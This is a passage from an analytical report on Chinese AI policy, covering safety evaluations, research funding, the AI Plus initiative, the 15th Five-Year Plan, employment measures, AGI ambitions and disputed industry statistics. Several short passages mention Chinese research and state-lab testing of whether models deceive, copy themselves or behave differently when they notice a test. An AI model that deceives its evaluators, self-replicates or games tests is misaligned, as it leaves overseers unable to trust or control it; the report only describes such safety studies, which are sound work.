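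The percentage may make developers look worse than they deserve. It covers releases since 2021, when hardly any developer published such tests, and it gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a flagship. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison, and companies may have tested in private. Counting companies instead of releases gives a milder result, since Labenz reports that five of ten publish safety evaluations. But the absence of combined tests for flagship models is the more serious finding, and it holds whichever way one counts.

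The companies with the strongest models are showing signs of change. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI was restricting the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

### How much money goes to safety research

China's public spending on AI safety research is unknown. The central science budget has no line for AI or AI safety. Tasks mainly about safe or controllable AI received an estimated 5% of the funding in the AI megaproject's calls up to 2022, and no evidence shows whether that share has since changed.

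Total public funding for AI research is also unknown, and CSET's rough estimate dates from 2018, so safety's current share cannot be calculated. Safety is also only one task among many at Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT. Even if their accounts were open, someone would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as safety spending at a laboratory that both builds and tests models.

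Private donations do not make up the shortfall. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety work in China has "basically no money". Chinese charities received about $21 billion for all causes in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States, and companies gave 77 per cent of it, mostly to established causes such as health and education. A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits that fund work in China to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision. Young researchers with unpopular ideas about AI risk therefore need the support of a university or a state laboratory.

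Yet the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety in Concordia's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz puts the figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. Some of the Chinese papers study whether models can copy themselves and whether they behave differently when they notice a test. Paper counts don't measure quality, but they show that universities are supporting the work in some way, however the funding is officially labelled.

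### How seriously to take these bodies

*China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, by Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that Chinese progress is the problem. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for companies to slow down, China Daily dismissed the call as a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer reads this as a refusal to accept limits proposed by an American competitor, not as evidence of what officials think of the danger.

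In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) finds only limited signs that Beijing is concerned about large-scale threats from AI, and thinks officials care more about deepfakes of leaders, psychological dependence and unrest. One reason he gives is that Chinese companies are short of computing power and so expect rapid AI self-improvement to be a long way off, a view policymakers seem to share. CAICT's November 2025 ranking fits his account well, but TC260's September 2026 framework, which warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, fits it less well.

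Events at the World Internet Conference in November 2025 support Chan's view. The conference belongs to the Cyberspace Administration. An expert group co-led by Zeng Yi published a report there calling for international emergency rules, including powers to suspend risky experiments and halt deployment. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

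Diplomacy was also a motive. Singer and colleagues think the Party backed the Association mainly to gain a place in global discussions. But motives matter less once an institution starts testing models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested them for deception and self-replication. CAICT has put deception and loss of control on its testing list, though its published results cover more ordinary faults. Nobody is obliged to act on a bad result, though the government can hold back an industry it wants to promote. Labenz notes that in 2023 it kept finished chatbots off the market for about six months while officials wrote the rules. The purpose of that delay was to control what chatbots told the public.

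Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a similar power for catastrophic risks. His "safety valve", described in an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. It would cover models inside laboratories, which filing does not. He proposed adding it after China passes a general AI law, and conceded that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one.

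## AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan, 2025 and 2026

While these bodies were learning how to test AI, the government was promoting its use. The 2017 plan had set Chinese scientists the goal of catching up with the world's best and then overtaking them. By 2025 Chinese companies had strong models of their own, and the leadership turned to putting AI into factories, phones, schools and government offices.

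The name AI Plus recalls the "Internet+" campaign, through which AI first entered national planning in 2016. The policy began as a brief mention in the 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's annual speech to the legislature, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The State Council (2025) then set it out in opinions dated 21 August and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, in charge of coordination. In 2017 the science ministry had run the implementation office, so the change of agency fits the shift from research to use.

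### Six fields and eight kinds of support

| Field | What the State Council wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI that speeds up discovery and product development | Large models for science, shared datasets |
| Industry | AI at every stage from design to service, including farming | Crop breeding, farm drones, agents in finance and law |
| Consumption | New products and services for households | AI phones, connected cars, robots, companionship apps |
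| People's livelihoods | Changes to work, schooling and health care | Virtual teachers, health assistants |
| Governance | AI in city services, public safety and environmental protection | Disaster warnings, policing, online monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Wider access to AI, with the United Nations as the main forum | Open-source technology, help for developing countries |

This list covers nearly all of Chinese life. In governance, officials would use AI to offer services before residents ask for them, warn of threats to public security and identify online information more precisely. As in 2017, much of the policy is about how the state can use AI.

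In the consumption field, the State Council encouraged companies to build companionship apps and saw a role for AI in giving people emotional comfort. Eight months later, five agencies banned virtual partners for minors. The two policies are compatible, since adults may still use such apps, but the government promoted the product before settling its limits. The 2017 plan had left a similar gap between promotion and regulation.

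The opinions also list eight kinds of support: models, data, computing power, application testing, open source, talent, policy and security. Much of this continues older programmes, such as those for chips and computing clusters. Newer ideas include having publicly funded projects lawfully release copyrighted material for AI development, and possibly giving people who supply data a share of the revenue. National pilot bases would let companies try out AI for their industry, and officials would tolerate some failed experiments. The State Council promised more financial support but did not specify an amount.

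The text uses two of the official phrases on control. "Secure and controllable" is one of five general requirements for the whole initiative. In the passage on global cooperation, "safe, reliable and controllable" describes the development of AI, as it did in 2017. The security measures are more specific about AI systems, listing black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as risks. Ministries are to build the monitoring, warning and response systems that Xi had asked for in April.

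### What 70 and 90 per cent measure

The opinions set two numerical targets. Use of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The other goals have no numbers. The "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth by 2030, and China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

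CSET's translation uses "penetration rate" for the first target and "adoption rate" for the second, but the Chinese term is the same in both (普及率) and means how widely something has spread. The State Council did not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households, companies or devices. It also did not define a "new generation" device, give a starting figure or name an agency to measure the rate.

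Whether officials count AI-equipped phones or the use of agents could decide whether China meets the target. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 800 own a phone with an AI assistant and 100 have ever given a task to an agent. The town has passed the 2027 target if officials count phones, but is far short of it if they count the use of agents. If phone makers build AI into every new model, people will meet the phone-based target by replacing their old phones, even if they never use the AI functions.

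Some news reports have made the target sound much more ambitious. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility*, a South China Morning Post article, describes it as integrating AI into 90 per cent of China's economy, but the opinions set no target for the economy as a whole. An official figure on manufacturing is easier to interpret because its sample is defined. By the end of 2025, over 30 per cent of manufacturers with main business revenue of at least 20 million yuan a year had adopted AI, according to Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* The figure doesn't distinguish factories that use AI to run their furnaces from those that have only bought a chatbot for the sales office.

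Local governments have copied the national target. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set the same goal of over 90 per cent by 2030. It added a goal that the State Council had left out, for the core industries of the city's intelligent economy to exceed 250 billion yuan. Officials can add up sales more easily than they can measure the percentage, so the yuan figure may guide their work more.

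### One industry's list of tasks

Ministries had to turn the opinions into plans for their own fields. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning commission issued *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which covers government offices but does not tell them how to choose a model. The manufacturing plan, which MIIT and seven other bodies completed that December, is far easier to check because it sets goals for 2027.

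| Goal | Number | What officials still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose large models in use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 | Whether the use is "deep" |
| Industrial agents | 1,000 | Whether they are "high-level" |
| Industrial datasets | 100 | Whether they are "high-quality" |
| Application scenarios to spread to other firms | 500 | Whether they are "typical" |
| Companies that dominate an ecosystem | 2 or 3 | Whether they have global influence |
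| Benchmark enterprises | 1,000 | Which companies to select |

The guidance for steel, one of the industries covered in an appendix, shows what a company would do. The industry first builds shared datasets and a store of expert knowledge, which developers use to train models of each stage of production. AI agents then monitor the equipment, adjust the settings, forecast the quality of the steel and revise the schedule when something changes. A mill that did all this could count in four rows of the table by supplying a dataset, an agent and a scenario and by becoming a benchmark enterprise.

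Nearly all these goals count what companies make or what officials select. They do not measure whether a mill wastes less metal or has fewer accidents, which is the point of installing AI. MIIT seems aware of the problem, since it also promised to estimate the size of the AI industry and develop measures of how companies use AI. Such measures could eventually define the 70 per cent target, but the ministry set no date for them.

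The manufacturing plan relies on existing funding and on the national AI fund. It encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of renting chips and using models. It also aims for a secure and reliable supply of core AI technologies by 2027. This deadline is ambitious, because China's leading laboratories still wanted American chips in late 2026.

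### Open source as policy

Nearly all these documents support open source. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' degrees and in staff assessments. MIIT wanted new licences suited to AI, since a model includes data and trained parameters as well as code. It also wanted open-source events on university campuses. The OpenAtom Foundation, which Chinese technology companies and banks set up, had been running campus tours since 2023 to recruit programmers.

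In the March 2026 Government Work Report, Premier Li Qiang said that Chinese large models were leading the global open-source ecosystem, and he promised more support for open-source communities. Open source has also become part of employment policy. In October the State Council's General Office proposed high-quality open-source projects as a way to help people start businesses, according to the technology site ITHome, which published long extracts from the text.

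Open models suit a policy of spreading AI because a small factory can download one, adapt it and run it on its own machines without paying for each use. They also suit companies that are short of chips. In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale described DeepSeek's release of its models as a commercial bet. A company with little computing power can give its models away and compete on efficiency, which also happens to serve the state's goals.

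Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, noted in the same forum that the American and Chinese governments both favour open-source AI despite its safety risks. The US AI Action Plan is more explicit about the strategic value of having other countries build on a country's models. He also noted that the Chinese plan does not stop a company such as Alibaba from keeping its best models closed. The plan supports open communities and projects, and companies decide what to publish, though the export restrictions proposed in October 2026 could take that choice away from a few of them.

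### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The plan's 18 parts cover subjects from grain to national defence, and most of the material on AI is in Part Four, on digital technology. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has translated the full text into English as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

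News coverage concentrated on a promise of "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) linked the phrase to China's bid for leadership in AI and quantum technology. But the plan promises these measures (超常规措施, "unconventional measures" in EUCLERA's version) for integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The next section, on frontier research, covers AI and quantum technology and does not repeat the promise.

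The plan therefore uses its most urgent language for technologies that China depends on other countries for. AI benefits indirectly, because it needs chips and basic software. Most of the measures are ways to organise and pay for research. The state can open a problem to any team that thinks it can solve it, have several teams compete using different approaches, offer prizes, or pay a subsidy only after the work succeeds.

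Self-reliance appears again in the chapter on computing power, which calls for hardware and software that are autonomously controllable and work together. Xi used nearly the same words to the Politburo in April 2025. The word "controllable" appears nowhere else in EUCLERA's translation of the three chapters on digital technology, so in those chapters it refers only to supply. The plan also lists tasks for AI research, including high-performance chips, new model designs and algorithms whose decisions people can interpret. Interpretable algorithms are one of the few items that would help people control a system.

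Specialists in DigiChina's forum interpreted the computing policy differently. Paul Triolo thought Beijing now wanted not only to catch up in chip manufacturing but to build a whole system of chips, software, data and applications that could withstand foreign pressure. Kendra Schaefer saw an attempt to get more out of the chips China already has. Besides the underused local data centres, many state bodies kept small ones of their own. Cloud use among Chinese organisations was about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Moving these organisations to large cloud providers would make fuller use of scarce chips.

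Schaefer also argued that the state could do little more to speed up chipmaking, which had become an engineering problem. The promise of unconventional measures suggests that China's leaders disagree. Both could be partly right, because prizes may help software or materials teams much sooner than they help a chip factory that lacks the best machines.

Sun described how the policy affects companies before they receive any orders. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips before the legislature approved the plan, because public-sector customers increasingly expected it. Sun was less sure that the state's technical bets were sound, and asked what would happen if they were not.

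The plan calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop in step (同步发展). It also calls for research on agents, robots that learn from the physical world, and groups of machines that cooperate. The same sentence in the plan ends with a phrase that drew much of the foreign attention, "exploring pathways" to general AI (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

The plan's 20 main indicators include life expectancy, forest cover and grain capacity, but none is specifically about AI. The closest is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. This target is "anticipatory", the weaker of the plan's two types. It also covers much more than AI, so China could meet it even if AI grew slowly.

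At a press conference during the session, the planning commission's head, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The 2017 plan had set the same figure for related industries in the same year. Either the 2017 forecast was very accurate, or the definition of "related" is flexible enough to keep the figure the same despite nine years of change in the technology.

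### Managing risk over a model's life

Under Chapter 14 of the plan, which covers regulation, officials are to strengthen algorithm registration, security assessments and transparency rules, and to explore how to divide responsibility between developers, operators and users. The newest element is a risk management system for AI's "full lifecycle". In principle this could cover a model from training to retirement, including the months when a laboratory uses it only internally and filing does not apply. The plan does not specify what developers would have to do at each stage.

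The newsletter AI Safety in China considered the amount of safety material notable for a plan that covers the whole economy, although little of it was new policy. The only specific harms the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The newsletter thought general wording sensible in a document that has to remain relevant for five years, but such wording also lets regulators concentrate on familiar harms and put off the harder ones.

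For emerging industries, including robots with AI, the plan instead suggests "trigger-based" regulation. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained in DigiChina's forum that this means regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete problems appear. She thinks such tolerance helped China's internet industry grow, though sudden interventions later frightened investors.

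Lifecycle management is meant to find dangers before they cause harm, while under trigger-based regulation the government waits for signs of trouble before it acts. It can use both, checking some products more strictly than others. But a trigger may come too late for an agent that can act on thousands of computers within minutes. The plan has no rule for deciding which approach applies.

Jobs are another recurring concern. The plan calls for monitoring AI's effects on the labour market, retraining workers and helping people who lose their jobs. It would give priority to using robots in dangerous work and in industries that cannot find enough staff.

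The Government Work Report of March 2026 covered the same themes for a single year. It called for faster adoption of AI agents, addressed AI's effect on employment, and was the first such report to call for better AI governance. At the same session, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that people must use AI, benefit from it and keep it under their control. His ministry promotes the industry, so the remark suggests that human control had become part of the standard message on growth.

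### Fifty-two mentions or thirty

Many commentators measured AI's rise by counting how often the term appears in the plan, and they disagreed.

| Who counted | 15th plan | 14th plan |
|---|---|---|
| The Star, from the draft | 52 | 11 |
| Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's forum | 52 | 6 |
| Concordia AI, in AI Safety in China | 30 | No count |

Revisions during the session probably explain little of the gap. The draft submitted to the legislature on 5 March, the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026—2030年）规划纲要* (2026), had 62 chapters, as does the final Chinese text. Some wording may have changed, but hardly enough to account for 22 mentions of one term.

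The counting method matters more. A single box in the plan summarises AI Plus, and in EUCLERA's English version it contains the term 21 times, including seven in headings. Counting every appearance would include all 21, whereas counting passages would give one mention, or six. Leaving out the box would alone reduce 52 to 31. Differences in method are only a likely explanation, because none of the three counts comes with a description of how it was made, and an English translation does not repeat the term exactly as often as the Chinese.

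The two counts for the 14th plan probably differ for a similar reason, such as whether they include boxes or related words. The increase between the plans is therefore almost fivefold on one count and almost ninefold on the other. Either figure supports the view that AI went from one item on a list of technologies to a theme of the whole plan. Its place in the text is better evidence, since planners treated AI mainly as a research field in 2021 and gave its use a chapter and a box in 2026.

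### Blind investment

On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council warned officials against spending as much as possible on AI, which these plans could easily seem to encourage. The warning appeared in opinions on developing "new productive forces" (新质生产力), a term Xi introduced in 2023 for growth that comes from science, new technology and better industry.

The opinions contain 19 tasks, including AI Plus. They support AI in phones, cars, robots and traditional factories, and provide for more computing power and data. They also repeat the wording on monitoring, warning and emergency response, this time with the aim of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable". That standard phrase returned to a top-level document seven months after the five-year plan, whose digital chapters used "controllable" only for supply.

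This support came with warnings, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Officials should avoid bubbles, "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and the neglect of ordinary industry. They must not abuse policies in the name of new productive forces, and those responsible for major losses from blind investment will be held accountable. Xi had already warned about bubbles in March 2024, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao points out, but the new text is stronger because it includes a threat to hold officials responsible.

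The idle data centres and the Zibo investment fund had shown that this danger was real. The October opinions also address waste in research. According to Lianhe Zaobao, projects will have to plan from the start how their results will reach users, and inspectors will check at the end whether the results are being used. Under the old system, a laboratory could finish a project by meeting its technical targets, even if nobody used the result.

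A mayor would find it hard to follow both sets of instructions. AI Plus sets adoption targets and calls for officials to tolerate failed experiments, while the October opinions threaten punishment for expensive failures. When a data centre loses money, someone has to judge, already knowing the outcome, whether it was a reasonable experiment or a blind investment. Cautious officials may therefore support whatever Beijing has already approved. This would reduce waste in some places but also bring more cities into the same few industries, causing the crowding that the leadership wants to prevent.

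### Eighteen tasks on jobs

The State Council's General Office issued opinions on AI and employment on 16 October 2026 and published them a week later. The labour ministry had announced in January that it was drafting such a document (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). Huang's *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* described a broader plan in June that also relied on AI to create work.

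The October opinions set 18 tasks in six areas. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) lists the areas as job creation, the way companies adopt AI, training, employment services, workers' rights, and the monitoring of risks. These are the measures that matter most to a worker whose job AI might replace:

- Companies that introduce AI on a large scale should tell affected workers in advance and help them retrain or move to another post, during an "unemployment buffer period".
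- Projects that could have a large effect on jobs should go through an employment risk assessment, if they are in fields where companies need permission to operate.
- Labour-intensive industries should control the scope, intensity and pace of their use of AI.
- Local governments should include AI in their plans for dealing with mass unemployment.

The buffer period attracted the most attention, but it is weaker than some reports suggested. In the text that ITHome quotes, the General Office "encourages" (鼓励) companies to explore it, whereas UDN's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* says they are required to. Opinions carry no penalties, so a company that replaced its call centre with AI agents overnight would break no rule in this document, although labour law may still limit how it dismisses people. The risk assessments could have more force, because an agency that grants permission to operate can delay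 a project until it has seen one.

The government also expects AI to create jobs. It wants new occupations such as AI trainer. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業，減緩AI應用就業替代影響* (2026) reports a regional division of labour in which eastern provinces would develop the core industry, while central and western ones would take on work such as labelling data and making smart devices. Those jobs may come to poorer regions quickly, but AI is also becoming able to label data.

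Officials have reason to worry about unemployment. In September 2026 the urban unemployment rate was 5.2 per cent, and 18 per cent among non-students aged 16 to 24. In 2017 the vice-minister Li Meng had said that technology would create far more jobs than it destroyed. The government still hopes this is true, but it is also preparing for the possibility that it is not.

The AI adoption targets compete with the goal of protecting jobs. A ministry could raise AI use fastest in labour-intensive industries, where it would also put the most people out of work. The five-year plan lists unemployment below 5.5 per cent among its main indicators but has no indicator for AI use. An ambitious official therefore has more reason to protect jobs if the two goals conflict.

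### Application or general AI

Many foreign analysts describe Chinese AI policy as practical, saying that China concentrates on putting existing AI to work while American companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Plus targets, the manufacturing plan and the five-year plan's chapter on applications all support this view, as does the absence of any date or numerical target for AGI in these documents.

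Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disputes this reading. He argues that the Party wants both wide use and advanced research, and that they help each other, because wide use brings income and political support while advanced research gives China control over the most important technology. His evidence starts with the 2017 plan, which included research on general AI models and theory. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened, with support from the city and from the science and education ministries, to build agents with the core mental abilities of people. Beijing's city government adopted measures on general AI in 2023, Anhui province had a three-year plan for it, and Shanghai set up its own programme in April 2025.

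A public institute whose purpose is to build human-like agents shows that at least part of the state has pursued general AI for years. The AI Plus opinions are much weaker evidence. Johnson presents them as tying general AI to national targets, but CSET's translation does not use the term, and he has to treat smart devices and agents as a form of it. That definition would count ordinary use of an AI phone as a contribution to building AGI. Some of the local programmes were also competitions for AI applications, such as one in Inner Mongolia that drew over 120 companies.

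The term 通用人工智能 can mean artificial general intelligence, in the American sense of a system with abilities as broad as a person's, or general-purpose AI, such as a model that can do many tasks. AI Safety in China warns that the term does not necessarily carry the associations of "AGI", and Johanna Costigan made the same point in DigiChina's forum. A city that holds a "general AI" competition may therefore only be looking for useful applications of chatbots.

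The five-year plan appeared five months after Johnson's article and gives his case some support. AI Safety in China reports that it was the first major national document to use the term "general AI" since a brief mention by the Politburo in 2023. The plan's phrase "exploring pathways" resembles "exploring new paths" to general AI in Beijing city's 2023 measures, so a local aim may have become a national one. But AI Safety in China interprets the plan's phrase as cautious, with no sign of a timetable or of confidence in any one method.

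Costigan noted that general AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the 2026 Government Work Report. She took this to mean that officials consider it worth pursuing over several years but not urgent enough for one year's priorities. Some company leaders have endorsed the goal without needing a state target. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks openly about building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the final goal.

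The state's spending is better evidence of its goals than its vocabulary is. State investors bought into DeepSeek in 2026, knowing what its founder wanted to build. The five-year plan also provides for studies on whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A company does not need such a cluster to put an assistant on a phone, although one can also serve many ordinary users at once. These decisions suggest that Beijing is keeping the option of general AI open and letting companies take most of the initiative.

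The application reading is therefore a good guide to what officials have to deliver by 2027 and 2030, but not to what Chinese laboratories are trying to build. Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois, quoted by MIT FutureTech, said that Chinese policymakers had worried five years earlier about falling too far behind the United States and now saw a real chance to lead. If the cluster studies end with the state building a cluster and reserving it for a few leading laboratories, Johnson's case will be much harder to dismiss.

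## What the plans have and have not achieved

Chinese officials say China reached the best-known target of the 2017 plan, a core AI industry of over 400 billion yuan by 2025, three years early. *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (Global Times, 2022) reports that the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, said in June 2022 that the industry had already passed that mark. Officials report more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, three times the target.

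### Counting the core industry

Figures on progress toward the earlier target, 150 billion yuan by 2020, conflict. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) cites a vice-minister of industry, Wang Zhijun, and by his figure the core industry had to triple in a year to meet the target. But the state think tank CAICT put the AI industry at $43.4 billion in 2020, according to China's State Council (2021), which is about 300 billion yuan, or twice the target. CAICT also reported growth of 15 per cent that year, which implies about 260 billion yuan for 2019, five times Wang's figure. A conference document cited in Xinhua's *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018) gave over 70 billion yuan for 2017, which is also higher than Wang's figure for 2019.

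The industry is very unlikely to have shrunk between 2017 and 2019, so these sources must have counted different things. Depending on the count, China either fell far short of its 2020 target or easily exceeded it. The reported figure rose from Wang's 51 billion yuan to Xiao's 400 billion in two and a half years. At CAICT's growth rate for 2020, that increase would have taken about fifteen years, so much of it probably came from a wider definition of the industry.

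Estimates of the AI industry's size in 2024 also disagree. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) estimates over 900 billion yuan, while People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025) gives the China Internet Network Information Center's figure of over 700 billion. The Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) claims that the capital had nearly 350 billion yuan, half the national total. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) reports over 550 billion yuan after growth of more than 30 per cent, which implies about 420 billion for 2024. Together the two cities would have had about 770 billion yuan, more than the internet centre's national total.

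CAICT first gave the 1.2 trillion yuan figure for 2025 as a forecast in January 2026. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, gave the same figure in March, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). CAICT belongs to his ministry, so both figures probably come from the same estimate.

CAICT divides the industry into infrastructure, models and frameworks, and applications. TechNode (2025) gives the 2024 revenue of each segment, and Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives each segment's growth in 2025. Applying these growth rates to the 2024 revenues shows how much the result depends on how the industry is defined.

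| What counts as core | 2024 (billion yuan) | 2025 (billion yuan) | 2025 against the target of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and frameworks | 32 | 91 | Less than a quarter |
| The same plus infrastructure | 341 | 584 | Almost one and a half times |
| The same plus applications | 908 | 1,275 | More than three times |

The first row is too strict, because models cannot run without computing power. The second seems the fairest reading of "core", and by that count China met the target in 2025, the year it was due. The third row adds the application layer, whose growth in 2024 came from AI phones, computers and connected vehicles. If CAICT counts the full price of a phone with an AI assistant, most of the amount counted is for parts such as the screen, battery and camera. Such products could equally belong to related industries, for which the 2017 plan set a separate and much larger target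 of 5 trillion yuan by 2025. None of the official announcements above gives a result for that target.

In *Research on Statistics and Accounting of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chinese statisticians Peng, Peng and Chen (2022) found no unified standard for measuring AI and said that statistics lagged behind practice. Zhu, Geng and He, one of whom works at the National Bureau of Statistics' research institute, still call a monitoring system an "urgent need" in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Their proposed list of AI industries for Zhejiang province includes all chip and computer manufacturing, digital content for games and animation, and internet platforms for everyday services, so all of a food delivery app's business would presumably count as part of the AI industry.

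CAICT is leading the drafting of two standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies. These should make future figures comparable, though CAICT, which produces the headline estimate, will also have written the definition behind it.

All these figures measure sales, so they count some goods twice. Value added is a better measure, and China's National Bureau of Statistics uses it for the wider digital sector. Its *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts the sector's value added at 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024. An equivalent figure for AI would be smaller than 1.2 trillion yuan, but it would show what the industry contributes to the economy.

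### World-leading in what?

The plan set no numerical targets for its other 2025 goals. China was to lead the world in some technologies and applications, make major breakthroughs in basic theory, and be able to assess AI's security and keep it under control.

China has met the first of these goals. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen 2026) reports that on 10 March 2026 Chinese developers had produced seven of the 28 strongest language models on the Artificial Analysis index, second only to American developers. Li reports that China also ranked first in downloads of open-source models over the previous year. By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest American ones.

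Two other popular statistics are less informative. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) counts 1,509 Chinese models among 3,755 worldwide, but this count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) carries a report that China holds 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, but patents also vary in value.

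Theory is harder to judge. In its report, CAICT credits DeepSeek with GRPO, which it calls the most widely used algorithm for training large models by trial and reward. GRPO is a real and widely used contribution, but it improves a known method. CAICT also concedes that trillion-parameter models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Ant Group did not produce a leap like the one from OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that made step-by-step reasoning standard. This is a candid assessment for a state institute, and it suggests that China was still following others on the largest advances.

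Published figures on AI talent mostly compare Chinese cities with each other. Beijing's government says the city has more than 40 per cent of the country's top AI talent, but that figure doesn't show how China compares with the United States. DeepSeek's hiring, mostly from Chinese universities, is better evidence that China has narrowed the gap in top talent that the drafters admitted in 2017.

The security goal is partly met. The filing system tests chatbots against a published standard at a scale few countries attempt. In Shanghai alone, 137 large models have passed, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. The tests mostly cover models' outputs. The government does not appear to test models that laboratories keep for internal use, and the minister of state security was still asking for a risk-monitoring platform in September 2026, nine months after the deadline.

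### Studies of state support

Growth alone doesn't prove that the plans caused it. The 2017 plan applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected part of China to use for comparison. Economists have instead studied kinds of support that only some companies received.

The strongest of these studies, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), examines facial recognition companies that worked for the police. These companies need huge numbers of faces to train their software, and police cameras supply them. The three economists linked nearly every Chinese facial recognition company to its government contracts and to the official register of software products, and used a neural network to sort the products into commercial and government ones. They classed a contract as "data-rich" if the local authorities had already bought more high-resolution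 cameras than the median prefecture.

Any police contract brings a company money, reputation and official contacts, but a contract in a city full of cameras also provides far more video to learn from than one in a city with few. Comparing how much companies' output changes after each kind of contract therefore isolates the value of the data. Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than the others and also produced more government software, so working for the police did not crowd out their other business.

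The economists found no difference between the two groups of companies in the years before the contracts, which is evidence against the usual objection that better companies win better contracts. The result also held when they accounted for each company's age, capital and earlier output, though they could not rule out every hidden difference that changes over time. The study's narrow scope is a larger limitation. It counts products without measuring their quality or sales, and it compares only companies that won police contracts, so it does not show the effect of winning one. It also provides little evidence about chatbots, which learn mainly from text.

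The study also does not evaluate the AI plan. Police were buying facial recognition in large quantities for surveillance by 2014, three years before the plan existed. The boost to commercial AI was a by-product of the state's effort to control society.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital up to mid-2023. Most of the money went through other funds, so the researchers followed it through four layers of ownership to the companies. About 23 per cent, or $210 billion, went to AI companies. However, the study defines an AI company very loosely, and found 1.4 million of them in the business register, while CAICT counts about 6,600.

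Government funds chose companies that had previously released less software than those private investors chose, but the government-backed companies then increased their output faster. The government invested first in 71 per cent of companies with both kinds of investor, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

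The study does not prove that officials can pick winners. A company with little software can double its output more easily than one with a lot. The researchers call their findings "descriptive facts" and warn that their investment data may overrepresent prominent and successful deals. They did not compare the gains with the cost, and the Stanford summary concludes that it "remains unclear" whether the return justifies the spending.

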